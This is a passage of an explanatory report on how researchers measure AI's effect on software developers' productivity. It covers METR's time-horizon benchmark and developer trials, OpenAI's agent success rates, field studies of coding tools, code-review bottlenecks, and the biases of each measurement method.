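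When success depends only weakly on task length, the time horizon formula can turn a small gain in ability into a large gain in horizon. Suppose a model's success rate on tasks of a given length rises from 50% to 60%. With β = 1, the slope measured for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, its horizon grows by a factor of 1.5. If success hardly falls with task length, so that β is only 0.2, the same improvement multiplies the horizon by 1.5^(1/0.2), or about 7.6.

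### The flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

Human time can also be a weak predictor within one part of a benchmark, as Nguyen and Fithian found for METR's software tasks of about 2 to 30 minutes. Their simpler model replaces the logarithm of task length in METR's formula with a flexible curve, *f*:

log(P / (1 − P)) = α − β·*f*(log₂ *t*)

P is the probability of success, *t* is the human time and α measures the ability of a particular AI. The curve can only rise or stay level, and it is the same for every AI. Longer tasks are much harder for AI than shorter ones where the curve is steep, and about as hard where it is level.

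Nguyen and Fithian tested this model, and a more elaborate one, by predicting results on groups of tasks they had left out of the fitting. Both models did better than a straight line on all 12 measures of accuracy, although many of the differences were small compared with the uncertainty.

A model whose horizon grows from 4 minutes to 15 improves only slightly on the fitted curve at tasks of any length, but on METR's chart this looks like almost two doublings. Most of the affected models date from the GPT-4 era and have horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For some of them, the new estimates fall outside METR's original 95% confidence intervals. For the strongest models, the straight line and the curves give nearly the same results.

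The reanalysis does not explain why the curve is flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Part of the reason may be that human times for short tasks include a lot of overhead. In recordings of contractors doing 5-to-15-minute tasks, METR's researchers found that people spent 25 to 75% of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. If this overhead varies from task to task for reasons that don't affect AI, human time becomes a worse guide to how hard a task is for a model.

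METR's original chart may still track general ability well, even where its labels in minutes and hours are misleading. When Nguyen and Fithian rescaled their own estimates of each AI's ability to fit the chart, the estimates almost exactly matched METR's time horizons. The relationship between task length and difficulty could become flat or steep again for tasks longer than those in the current suite, which go up to about 30 hours. Comparisons between models with very long horizons would then be misleading too.

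### Success rates on OpenAI's own research tasks

Records of AI use at work can also be compared with the benchmark. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimated how often coding agents completed tasks from the company's researchers without human intervention. The figures below come from EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The last column shows what METR's formula, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet's slope, predicts for a model with a 27-hour horizon, the highest METR reported for public models in November.

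| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 | Prediction from a 27-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% | about 90% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% | about 83% |

Fitting METR's formula to OpenAI's two October figures gives a 50% point of about 2.2 hours, roughly one twelfth of the benchmark horizon. The same calculation for March gives about 50 minutes. The twelvefold difference is within the 5- to 18-fold range from the contractor comparison, but this overlap does not confirm that missing context explains the difference, because the two measures differ in many other ways.

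OpenAI estimated how long each task would take a person, while METR timed people on many of its tasks. In an earlier report with the same main title, *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI used an AI agent to classify whether tasks had succeeded and left out those with uncertain outcomes. Leaving them out would bias the success rate if successes were easier or harder to confirm than failures. OpenAI updated its method for the November comparison, so some of these details may not apply to it.

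Researchers also choose which tasks to give agents. As agents improve, researchers may hand over harder or vaguer work of the same estimated length, which would hide some of the improvement. They may also learn which tasks suit agents, which would make the agents look better. OpenAI cautions that the rise from 23% to 46% does not isolate a change in capability. The mix of tasks matters a great deal, since agents succeeded three times as often at monitoring training runs as at writing the code that runs finished models.

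Another difference is that models work alone on METR's benchmark, while an OpenAI researcher can step in at any time. The researcher might do so to save a few minutes or because the goal has changed, even if the agent could have succeeded alone. According to the September report, over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months had involved at least one intervention. The share of tasks completed without help can therefore be low even when the share completed overall is much higher. The difference in human time depends on how long the interventions take.

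## What other workplace studies found, and where teams lose the time saved

OpenAI's success rates do not show whether its researchers got more work done. Several other groups have tried to measure that for software developers, and most found gains. METR's 19% slowdown is unusual, but the studies measure such different things that averaging their results would make little sense.

### Experiments before coding agents

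The best-known early figure comes from *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023), in which 95 developers had to write a web server in JavaScript as quickly as possible. Those with GitHub Copilot, which then mainly suggested code as the developer typed, took 56% less time, a speedup factor of about 2.3. The task was very small, and nobody had to understand an old codebase or satisfy a maintainer. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, found that this result was the most-repeated productivity figure in the material it covered.

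In the summer of 2024, Paradis, Grey and colleagues gave 96 Google engineers a more realistic task, adding a logging service to ten files of code they had not seen before (*How much does AI impact development speed?*, 2024). A randomly chosen half could use three AI features for completing and editing code. That half averaged 96 minutes, and the rest averaged 114. After adjusting for differences between the developers, the researchers estimated that access to AI saved 21% of the time, with a 95% interval from a 40% saving to a 3% slowdown. The task counted as complete once the tests passed, so the times left out any review.

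*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2026) studied developers doing their ordinary jobs. Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company gave a random subset of developers access to an AI code-completion tool. Across 4,867 developers, those who used it completed 26% more pull requests. The standard error of 10.3 points implies a 95% interval of roughly 6% to 46%. Less experienced developers gained more, which is consistent with METR's poor result for highly experienced developers.

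### Field studies of coding agents

The tools in those experiments suggested or edited code but did not work through a task on their own. Most later research on agents uses records from companies or GitHub, without random assignment. A common method, difference-in-differences, compares the change in adopters' output with the change over the same months among similar people who did not adopt AI. It works only if both groups' output would have followed the same trend without AI.

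*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared 806 open-source projects that adopted Cursor, mostly between August 2024 and March 2025, with 1,380 similar projects that did not. Adopters added three to five times as many lines of code in the first month, but the gain had disappeared after two months. The researchers dated adoption from configuration files in each project, so they could not see how many contributors used Cursor or how often.

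Companies seem to have kept more of the gain. Suproteem Sarkar of the University of Chicago found that companies merged 39% more pull requests after Cursor made its agent the default. Schulz reports this finding in *The productivity impact of coding agents*, a summary on Cursor's own website.

In *GitHub Copilot and Developer Productivity*, Heilman, Kyllo and Murphy-Hill (2026) followed 16,223 Microsoft engineers for 43 weeks of 2025. Engineers completed 40.5% more pull requests in the weeks when they used Copilot most than in weeks when they did not use it, for the same amount of time spent coding and browsing. An unusually productive week could raise both Copilot use and output, so the researchers checked for this. Using Microsoft's AI in programs such as Word and Teams barely predicted an engineer's pull requests, and an engineer's Copilot use barely predicted teammates' output, so general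 enthusiasm for AI or a team deadline is unlikely to explain the result. But engineers may still have used Copilot more in weeks when their tasks suited it.

Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, examined Microsoft's rollout of Claude Code and Copilot CLI in early 2026. They used engineers who never adopted either tool to predict what early adopters would have done without the tools. Adopters merged 24% more pull requests than predicted over about four months. The estimate was 29% for February and 20% for March and April, a difference well within the margin of error. Microsoft's engineers already had other forms of Copilot, so the 24% is on top of any gain from those older tools. All three researchers work for Microsoft, which sells AI tools, and they acknowledge that this may have shaped their interpretation.

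*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest gain inside a single company. In June 2025, the company's technology chief set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year, and the company put no limit on AI spending. By April 2026, pull requests per active developer had reached 2.09 times their early-2025 level. Comparing each developer with colleagues in the same months gave a factor of 1.46. The rest of the increase reached everyone at about the same time, and the researchers could not tell how much of it came from AI. Two stricter statistical methods put the average effect of adoption at 14% and 18%, neither clearly different from zero. The researchers think those methods understate an effect that grows as people use AI more.

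Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, combined GitHub records with Microsoft's data on AI use for more than 100,000 developers. They matched each AI adopter with a similar developer from one year earlier, because many people who seem not to use AI today may be using it privately.

| Study | Participants | Work | AI tools | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
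| Peng and colleagues | 95 developers | One small web server | Copilot code completion | Time | −56% |
| Paradis and colleagues | 96 Google engineers | One set task in unfamiliar code | Google's completion and editing tools | Time | −21% (−40% to +3%) |
| Cui and colleagues | 4,867 developers at three companies | Their own | Code completion | Pull requests | +26% (about +6% to +46%) |
| Becker and colleagues | 16 experienced open-source developers | 246 of their own tasks | Mostly Cursor with Claude models | Time | +19% (+2% to +39%) |
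| He, Miller and colleagues | 806 open-source projects | Their own | Cursor | Lines added | 3 to 5 times as many in month one, no gain after month two |
| Heilman and colleagues | 16,223 Microsoft engineers | Their own | Copilot in code editors | Pull requests, at equal coding time | +40.5% in heaviest-use weeks |
| Murphy-Hill and colleagues | Early adopters at Microsoft | Their own | Claude Code and Copilot CLI | Merged pull requests | +24% (+14.5% to +33.7%) |
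| He, Agarwal and colleagues | 802 developers at one company | Their own | Cursor and Claude Code | Pull requests | +46% compared with colleagues |
| Demirer and colleagues | Over 100,000 GitHub developers | Their own | Code completion, then agents | Commits | +180% |

Only the first four studies used random assignment. A plus sign means a gain in the results for output, but a slowdown in the results for time. Completing 26% more pull requests in the same hours would mean the same work took 21% less time, but only if each pull request contained as much work as before.

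### How output counts can mislead

The size of the gain depends heavily on what a researcher counts. For the developers that Demirer and colleagues studied, adopting every generation of AI tools had these effects:

| Count | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

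A release is a numbered version of the software that people can install. Some of the drop from 17.3 to 1.3 probably reflects wordier code and smaller submissions. The rest may be real work that was held up before release. The counts alone aren't enough to tell how much each contributed.

*The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) quotes data from Faros AI with a similar difference. Teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more pull requests but completed only 21% more tasks. These are a vendor's figures, and the heavy users may have differed from other teams in many ways.

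People can also change how they work when their employer counts pull requests. He, Agarwal and colleagues found no sign that developers had split up their work to reach the company's target. The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, and new features and bug fixes increased more than routine maintenance. But the extra lines may come from wordier code, and some of the fixes may have repaired mistakes that AI had introduced. The researchers lacked the records needed to check.

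A count can also miss a real improvement. Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, studied a 19-day period in June 2026 when a US export-control order cut off access to Claude Fable 5. Most of its users switched to Claude Opus 4.8, which scored about 11 points lower on SWE-Bench Pro. The share of their pull requests merged within a week was only 1.4 percentage points higher when Fable 5 was available, and the interval included zero. Hua also found that people who upgraded to newer models, most of which scored 5 to 18 points higher on the benchmark, merged 2.4% more pull requests a week than people who did not switch (interval −4.9% to +10.2%).

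These results are only weak evidence that better models do not help. Developers were already merging more than nine in ten of their pull requests, so the merge rate had little room to rise. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, developers had merged 95% themselves, usually without anyone else's approval, so a merge mainly showed that the developer considered the work finished. The weekly count had more room to rise, but it covered only one week on each side of an upgrade and would miss time that developers saved and spent on something else.

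METR's 2025 trial avoided most of these problems because developers defined their tasks before they knew whether they could use AI. Researchers who use this design still have to check that people finish tasks to the same standard with and without AI, and they miss any extra work people take on only because AI makes it easy.

### From faster coding to slower delivery

Even if every extra pull request is useful, a team may not deliver much more. AI lets developers submit more changes, and often larger ones, but the number of people who know the project well enough to review them stays about the same, so changes wait longer. Reviewers under time pressure may miss defects, according to *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026). Someone must repair those defects later, and the repairs have to wait for review too.

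To see how large the effect can be, imagine a team that writes 8 new changes a day and has enough reviewers to check 10. One in ten merged changes later needs a repair, and reviewers check repairs first. AI then doubles the speed of coding. All the figures in this table are illustrative:

| | Before AI | Coding twice as fast | Coding twice as fast, more repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| New changes written per day | 8 | 16 | 16 |
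| Merged changes that need a repair | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 5 |
| Reviews possible per day | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| New changes merged per day | 8 | 9.1 | 8.3 |
| Gain in delivery | | 14% | 4% |
| New changes waiting after 20 working days | A few | 138 | 153 |

Before AI, the reviewers were already using 88% of their capacity, so doubling the supply of code could raise delivery by only 14%. If hurried reviews doubled the share of changes that needed repair, most of that gain would disappear. If one change in four needed repair, the team would deliver no more than before. A real team would keep the backlog from growing indefinitely, either by having developers help with reviews instead of writing code or by having reviewers check less.

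Delays grow even before reviewers reach their limit. In the simplest queueing model, where changes arrive at random and review times vary randomly, the average time from submission to the end of review is

1 / (reviews possible per day − changes arriving per day)

When 8.8 changes and repairs arrive each day, the average delay is 1/1.2, or about 0.8 days. When 9.4 arrive, it is 1/0.6, or about 1.7 days, so a 7% increase in arrivals doubles the delay. The team merges more changes in total, but a particular change is finished sooner only if AI saved more than 0.8 days of coding on it.

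Demirer and colleagues describe the same limit with a production function, a formula for how inputs combine into output. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the work AI produces and the human effort at the next stage, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. For a single stage in which both inputs start at 1 and have equal weight, the formula is

output = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

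*A* is the work coming from AI, and *H* is human effort. Doubling *A* raises output by 21%, and even an unlimited supply would raise it by only 26%. The equal weights are illustrative, and the real model has several stages. Demirer and colleagues obtained the 0.25 by fitting their model to the falling effects in the earlier table, so it is not separate evidence that human review causes the fall.

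### Measured effects on review and code quality

At the company with the doubling target, total pull requests rose to 3.1 times their earlier level while the number of reviewers rose only to 1.5 times, so each reviewer handled about twice as many. He, Agarwal and colleagues also compared AI-written pull requests with others by the same author in the same month. After adjusting for size, they found that the AI-written ones took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge. The AI-written ones did not go through more rounds of revision, so the delay probably came more from slow reviewing than from extra repair work.

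The company avoided a larger backlog partly by reducing human review. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a reviewer's comment fell from 39% to 21%. AI review rose from about 19% to 84%.

Reviewers elsewhere report similar pressure. In a survey for *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 78% said more pull requests have needed review since AI-written ones became common in their projects. One developer interviewed for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) complained that managers assume AI can do a task in 40 minutes, but that reviewing the code is "not factored into anything". The extra work may also be shared unevenly. In *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (2025), a study of Copilot in open source, only the most active quarter of contributors began reviewing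 for significantly more projects.

The evidence on code quality is mixed. After the open-source projects adopted Cursor, warnings from automatic code checkers rose by 30% and code complexity by 41%. Both increases lasted, and He, Miller and colleagues found that they predicted slower development later, which may help explain why the initial speedup faded.

By contrast, the share of pull requests that undid earlier changes did not rise at the company with the doubling target. In the two weeks after merging AI-written code, developers there were no more likely to follow up with a bug fix than with a new feature. The trade publication LeadDev reports that Sarkar also found no worsening in how often developers fixed or reverted code.

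Both sets of results could be correct. A revert means somebody noticed a fault and chose to undo the change, while complex code may work for months before it slows down the next person who has to edit it. The open-source projects also used earlier tools than the company did by 2026, and half of them had three contributors or fewer.

### Teams that escape the delay

Some developers have no review queue. Most of the pull requests in Hua's data waited less than half an hour because developers merged their own, so a shortage of reviewers cannot explain the lack of a measured gain there.

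Developers can also use some of the time they save to review code. Heilman and colleagues found that engineers at Microsoft wrote more pull requests and reviewed more of their colleagues' in weeks when they used Copilot more. In the illustrative team, moving people from coding to review would raise the limit of 10 reviews a day, but only if they knew the code well enough to review it.

Automated review increases capacity more directly, but it can also bring in more work. In *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?*, Xu, Medappa and Tunc (2026) studied 689 open-source maintainers who began using GitHub's Copilot Reviewer and 1,902 who did not. Human-written pull requests that the AI reviewed were merged slightly faster, with a 4% higher chance of merging at any given moment. But the maintainers handled about 10% more pull requests and 14% more review comments on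 each one. Pull requests from automated accounts, most of which follow fixed rules rather than use language models, took longer to merge. Some maintainers may have adopted the AI reviewer because their workload was already growing, which would make it appear to add more work than it did.

The company with the doubling target shows that a team can merge far more code if it lets AI do much of the reviewing. Reverts and early bug fixes would not reveal all the faults this may have let through, so they can't settle whether it was a good trade. According to estimates by He, Agarwal and colleagues, pull requests there rose by only about 12% when a developer first adopted AI, and most of the gain came with further use. But productive developers also use AI more, so some of that later gain may not be due to practice.

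A more drastic solution is to remove most handovers between people. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) describes a company that replaced a team with one developer directing several AI agents on an established system in a regulated business. A single case cannot show how often this would work, and a lone developer still has to check what the agents produce.

Teams may lose less of the time saved when they work on new projects. At the company with the doubling target, adopting AI raised a developer's pull requests by 44% in repositories created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, where the gain was not statistically significant. The newer repositories also used more modern technology, so age may not be the only cause. The pattern fits METR's trial, whose developers worked on projects about ten years old. A company that starts many new projects could therefore gain much more from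 the same model than one that mostly maintains old code.

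## Why later measurements are hard to read

Counts of commits and pull requests cannot show whether developers finish the same work in less time. METR designed its first trial to measure that, and in August 2025 it began a second trial with newer tools. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, reported that AI probably saved developers more time than it had in early 2025, but that the trial had become an unreliable way to measure how much.

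### Results of the second trial

METR paid 57 developers to work on their own open-source projects. Ten had taken part in the first trial, and METR recruited the other 47 from a wider range of projects, including smaller and newer ones. The developers had a median of ten years' experience. The data cover more than 800 tasks in 143 repositories, compared with 246 tasks in the first trial. As before, METR randomized each task after the developer had described it.

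By then, more open-source developers were using coding agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and METR had cut participants' pay from $150 an hour to $50.

| Group | Change in completion time | 95% interval | Speedup factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84 |
| Second trial, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22 |
| Second trial, 47 new recruits | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04 |

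METR (2026) calls the new results speedups of −18% and −4%, which is easy to misread. These figures are changes in time, so the returning developers took 18% less time when they could use AI, and the new recruits took 4% less. The interval around each estimate is wide enough to be compatible with AI making no difference or slowing developers down by as much as 9%. Combining the two estimates, with more weight on the more precise one, gives a change in time of about −6%, with an interval from roughly −16% to +5%.

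The evidence that AI's effect changed between the trials is slightly stronger than the evidence that AI saved time in the second one. The estimates of +19% in the first trial and −18% in the second differ by a little over two standard errors. The first estimate covers all 16 original developers but the second covers only the ten who came back, so some of the change may come from who took part. The gap between the returning developers and the new recruits is only about one standard error and could easily be due to chance.

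### Developers who refused and tasks they withheld

The confidence intervals cover only random variation. More developers and tasks would narrow them, but would not correct for people and tasks that never entered the trial.

By late 2025, more developers were refusing to do half their work without AI, even though METR paid them and let them choose the tasks. One of the original developers wanted to help but hesitated to return, saying "I really like using AI!" If those who refuse are the ones AI helps most, the average time saved among the remaining developers will be lower than it would be if everyone took part.

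Developers who joined could still withhold tasks. When METR surveyed them, 30% to 50% said they had not submitted some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. The share of tasks withheld is unknown. One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

A small example shows how this can hide a speedup. Suppose a developer has ten tasks to do:

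| | Number of tasks | Hours each without AI | Hours each with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tasks, submitted to the trial | 8 | 2 | 1.9 |
| Tasks that suit AI, withheld | 2 | 6 | 1 |

The eight submitted tasks would take 16 hours without AI and 15.2 hours with it, a change of −5%. All ten would take 28 hours without AI and 17.2 hours with it, a change of −39%. Even if the random assignment worked perfectly, the trial would show a change of −5%, because the developer did not submit the two tasks with the largest savings. The −39% figure holds only if the developer would have done all ten tasks without AI.

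METR thinks that selection affected a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the bias. But a minority can matter a lot if AI saves much more time on the missing work. If *w* is the share of no-AI working hours that the withheld tasks would have taken, then

overall change = (1 − *w*) × change on submitted tasks + *w* × change on withheld tasks

The next table applies this formula to the new recruits' −4%. The shares and savings are invented, since the trial did not measure either:

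| Share of hours withheld | AI cuts their time by 30% | By 60% | By 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −7% | −10% | −13% |
| 20% | −9% | −15% | −21% |
| 40% | −14% | −26% | −38% |

METR therefore considers its estimate a likely lower bound on the time AI saves these developers. That assumes the developers are at least partly right about where AI helps. In the first trial, Becker and colleagues found that developers could tell to some extent which tasks suited AI, but greatly overestimated the average benefit. People may also refuse to work without AI because it makes the work more pleasant. One participant compared working without it to walking across a city after getting used to Uber, which could describe the effort as much as the time. If the people and tasks left out gain no more than the rest, leaving them out does not make the estimate too low.

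The pay cut probably made the selection worse. Payment compensates developers for giving up AI, so when the rate falls, those who value AI most tend to decline. METR thinks higher expectations of AI were the main cause of the increase in refusals and that the lower rate contributed. But because the pay fell while the tools improved, the increase doesn't reliably measure how much more useful AI had become.

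### Unfinished tasks

If developers withhold some tasks before random assignment, the comparison is still fair for the tasks they submit, but it can become unfair if they abandon tasks after assignment. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of those tasks.

Suppose developers get four tasks to do without AI and four similar ones to do with it. Without AI, three would take two hours each and the fourth would take ten. With AI, the first three still take two hours each and the fourth takes four. AI reduces the total from 16 hours to 10, or by 38%. If developers abandon the ten-hour task, the average time per finished task is 2 hours without AI and 2.5 hours with it, so AI appears to increase task time by 25%. Adjusting for developers' forecasts, as METR did in the first trial, would correct much of this error if developers had expected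 the fourth task to be long. It would correct less if they found out only after starting.

Some developers also told METR that the quality of their finished work differed between the two conditions, for example in how much documentation or how many tests they wrote. If AI makes documentation easy and developers add more of it, the AI-allowed tasks include extra work and the time saving is understated, but if developers accept worse code from AI, the saving is overstated. METR judged these problems less severe than the missing developers and tasks.

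### Timing people who run several agents

Developers often work on something else while an agent is running, which makes it hard to say how long each task took. For example, suppose two tasks would each take an hour by hand. With an agent, each needs 10 minutes of prompting, 40 minutes of waiting and 15 minutes of checking. A developer who prompts the two agents one after the other finishes checking the second task 80 minutes after beginning to prompt the first agent.

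| How the developer counts time | Average time per task | Apparent change |
|---|---|---|
| From starting each task to finishing it | 67.5 minutes | +13% |
| Total time for both tasks, divided by two | 40 minutes | −33% |
| Only prompting and checking | 25 minutes | −58% |

The same 80 minutes can therefore look like a slowdown or a large saving. The right count depends on what the developer did in the half hour when both agents were running. If they did other useful work, each task took about 25 minutes of their time, plus any time lost switching between tasks. If they only waited, each task took 40 minutes.

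METR considers the recorded times unreliable for developers who ran several agents at once. Those developers may be among those who gain most, so excluding them would create another selection effect. A better design would randomize larger blocks of work, such as a whole day, or let people do several trial tasks at once, and measure the total time.

### What transcripts can show

Researchers can avoid asking anyone to give up AI by estimating how long AI-assisted work would have taken by hand. In February 2026, Amy Deng of METR tried this with 5,305 transcripts of Claude Code sessions, which seven METR technical staff produced in January. A language model read a condensed version of each transcript and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce the successful parts. Deng divided this estimate by the time the person spent, counting every ten-minute window in which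 they typed at least one message. Each window counted once, even if the person was using several agents.

The estimated time-savings factors for this work ranged from about 1.5 to 13. The central estimates for the seven people ranged from 2.1 to 11.6, with a median of 3.9. These factors are far larger than those in the trial, but METR treats them as a soft upper bound on the true gain.

One reason is that the estimates of time without AI are probably too long. Deng compared the model's estimates with 34 made by staff. The model's were usually within a factor of two or three of the staff's, and most were longer. The model tended to count a session as successful if the user quit without complaining. It also assumed a generic experienced engineer would do the work, although staff usually specialize in the work they do and would finish it faster. Staff would never have done some of the work by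 hand. The recorded time with AI may also be too short, since it doesn't include time a person spends reading an agent's code without typing, even if that takes half an hour.

The transcripts also leave out the rest of the working day. The person with the lowest speedup factor, 2.1, used Claude Code for about 1.3 hours on average on the days they used it. If AI did not affect the rest of an eight-hour day, their speedup factor for the whole day was only about 1.2.

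People use Claude Code mostly on tasks where they expect it to help, so the transcripts contain too many tasks that suit AI, while the trial contains too few. The trial followed open-source developers in late 2025, and the transcripts came from seven METR staff in January 2026, so the two results are not lower and upper limits on the same quantity.

Deng also asked several staff how much faster Claude Code had made them over a few days. All their answers were lower than the central estimates from the transcripts, but there was no measured time without AI to check either against.

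### What people report

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 people in technical jobs. The largest group was 129 academics and PhD students, followed by 87 software engineers, 71 researchers and 48 founders or managers. METR asked in three ways how much AI had changed the value of their work, and the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. The median answer for speed was 3 times.

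On one of the value questions, the median respondent estimated a factor of 1.3 for March 2025 and 2 for March 2026, and predicted 2.5 for March 2027. This suggests respondents believe their gains are growing quickly. But all three figures come from the same survey, so the 2025 estimate depends on memory, and someone who expects AI to improve may assume it helped less in the past. METR wants to survey the same people again, which would let it compare their predictions with their later answers.

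The respondents were also far from a random sample. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and those who did may have been unusually interested in AI. METR staff and their contacts replied much more often. Of all the groups studied, METR staff reported the smallest gains. They may have been more careful because they knew that developers in the first trial had overestimated AI's effect by about 40 percentage points. They may also have overcorrected, or done different work from the other groups.

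METR examined the seven people who answered tenfold or more on at least two of the value questions. It could see public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. It was suspicious of two more. It thought a fifth did have agents doing an impressive amount of work, but that this was better described as more output than as more value. It had too little information to judge the other two.

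Most respondents gave fairly consistent answers, and METR removed only ten people for poor data. The answers could still be inaccurate, because people can report a mistaken belief consistently. METR found that the median respondent would give up 29% of a month's salary to keep using AI for that month. It considers this weak evidence, partly because the answers varied so much and because employers receive much of the value of the work.

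Surveys generally show larger gains than experiments do. Some of the difference may reflect real improvement in the tools, since METR notes that most of the relevant experiments used tools from 2024 or earlier, while most of the surveys came later. The choice of measure also makes the results hard to interpret. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* found 187 measures of productivity or related outcomes in the research it reviewed, but a typical study used only five.

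### Randomizing people instead of tasks

METR has considered giving each developer AI for all of their tasks or for none. Developers then could not withhold particular tasks to avoid doing them without AI. But even fewer people would join if they might have to work without AI for the whole study. The estimate would also be less precise, because differences in speed between developers would add noise. Those differences largely cancel out when each developer works both with and without AI.

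The loss of precision can be large. If developers' average times on similar work have a standard deviation of 0.5 on the log scale, a fairly slow developer takes about 1.65 times as long as a typical one. The trial would then need about 100 developers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an 18% time saving. That is 200 in total, compared with 57 in METR's second trial.

It is easier to recruit people who do not yet use the tool and give it to a random half of them. Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) describes such a trial, which began in March 2026. The researchers recruited social scientists who had not adopted coding agents, gave 400 of them two months of free access to Claude Code, and surveyed them and a control group over six months. Those with access started 14% more empirical projects but did not submit or post more papers.

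The control group in this trial was allowed to use AI. Among people given free access to Claude Code, 34% used AI to clean data and 42% used it to analyze data, compared with 25% and 35% of the control group. The trial therefore measured the effect of offering people Claude Code, which is probably smaller than its effect on people who use it heavily.

The trial also excluded people who had already chosen to use agents. Those people produced more research than non-adopters, but they may already have been more productive before they adopted agents. Six months may also be too short for additional projects to become papers.

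### Comparing one model with another

The fixed-task pilot that METR reported in November 2026 avoided several of these problems by giving everyone AI. When the task was to make a fine-tuning program run faster, people with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speedup factor of 1.8.

METR chose the task, so participants could not withhold it. They also had no reason to refuse to take part for fear of having to work without AI. The researchers measured success in both groups by the program's running time, and they counted the time people spent actively working, excluding time spent waiting for an agent.

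However, the pilot had no group working without AI, so the factor of 1.8 is the gain from replacing Opus 4.6 with Fable 5. The full gain from Fable 5 would be 1.8 times the speedup factor for Opus 4.6 compared with no AI on the same task, which the pilot did not measure. The total would be 1.5 if that factor were 0.84, as in the first trial, and 5.4 if it were 3.

The pilot also used a single task, chosen by researchers and easy to score. A stronger model may help much more on such a task than on ordinary work, where people must decide what to do and check whether the result is good enough. The pilot was mainly meant to test the method, and METR published it as an unpolished research note.

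Hua also compared Fable 5 with older models, but on developers' own work. During the 19 days when nobody could use Fable 5, there was little change in how often its users merged their pull requests. Hua suggests that developers were mostly giving agents tasks that the older models could already do. If so, a stronger model can save a lot of time on a hard task chosen by researchers without changing how often developers merge ordinary work.

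Hua's result also understates the effect of using Fable 5, because many people with access used something else. The model wrote 82% of the group's pull requests in its first three days but only 27% after access returned. Hua estimated that using it for a pull request raised the chance of a merge within a week by 2.7 percentage points, with an interval from −2.6 to +8.0.

As people stop working without AI, researchers could still estimate the overall speedup by comparing each new model with the one before it and multiplying the gains. The uncertainty would grow with every comparison, though, and the tasks would have to stay the same. If researchers switched to harder tasks as models improved, the product would no longer be the speedup on any particular kind of work.

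### How the methods compare

The directions in this table are judgements about these particular studies, and other versions of the same methods could have different biases.

| Method | What it measures | Likely direction of bias | What it can still show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomizing tasks, as in METR's second trial | Time on tasks that people are willing to do without AI | Understates the saving if the missing people and tasks gain more; timing errors can go either way | Whether AI saves time on the tasks that remain |
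| Randomizing people, as Anthropic did | The effect of giving people access to a tool | Understates the effect of using it, because some people do not use it and the control group may use AI too | Whether access changes what people start and finish over several months |
| Estimating savings from transcripts | Estimated time by hand, divided by time spent with AI | Overstates the saving | A rough upper limit, and which ways of working go with larger savings |
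| Surveying workers | What people believe AI has done for their speed or the value of their work | Probably overstates the gain | How beliefs differ between groups and change over time |
| Comparing models on a fixed task | Human time needed to reach the same result with each model | Probably overstates the gain on ordinary work, because the task is easy to score | Progress between models when nobody will work without AI |
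| Studying a sudden loss of access, as Hua did | Merge rates with and without a stronger model | Understates the benefit, because developers merge almost everything already | Whether a stronger model greatly changes how often work gets merged |

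## From time saved to value produced

Even an exact measurement of the time AI saves on a task would not show how much more a person achieves, because that also depends on how much of the job the task makes up and what the person does with the saved time.

The parts of a job that AI does not speed up limit the total gain. This is Amdahl's law. The computer engineer Gene Amdahl made the argument in 1967 about computers that split a program between many processors. If a share *f* of the work becomes *s* times faster and nothing else changes, then

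speedup factor for the whole job = 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

As *s* grows, *f*/*s* shrinks towards zero, so the factor can never exceed 1/(1 − *f*).

Suppose someone codes for four hours a day and spends another four in meetings. If AI makes coding four times faster, the same work takes five hours, a speedup factor of 1.6. Even if the AI wrote the code instantly, the meetings would still take four hours, so the factor could not exceed 2. The limit is lower when the faster part is a smaller share of the job. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), a paper on hardware design, gives an example in which a stage that takes a fifth of the time becomes 20 times faster, but the whole job becomes only 1.235 times faster.

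The formula describes steps that follow one another, but in real projects some steps overlap. Faster coding saves no calendar time if the code would have been ready before its review slot anyway. *When AI builds itself*, published by Anthropic in June 2026, reports that human code review has become a bottleneck there too.

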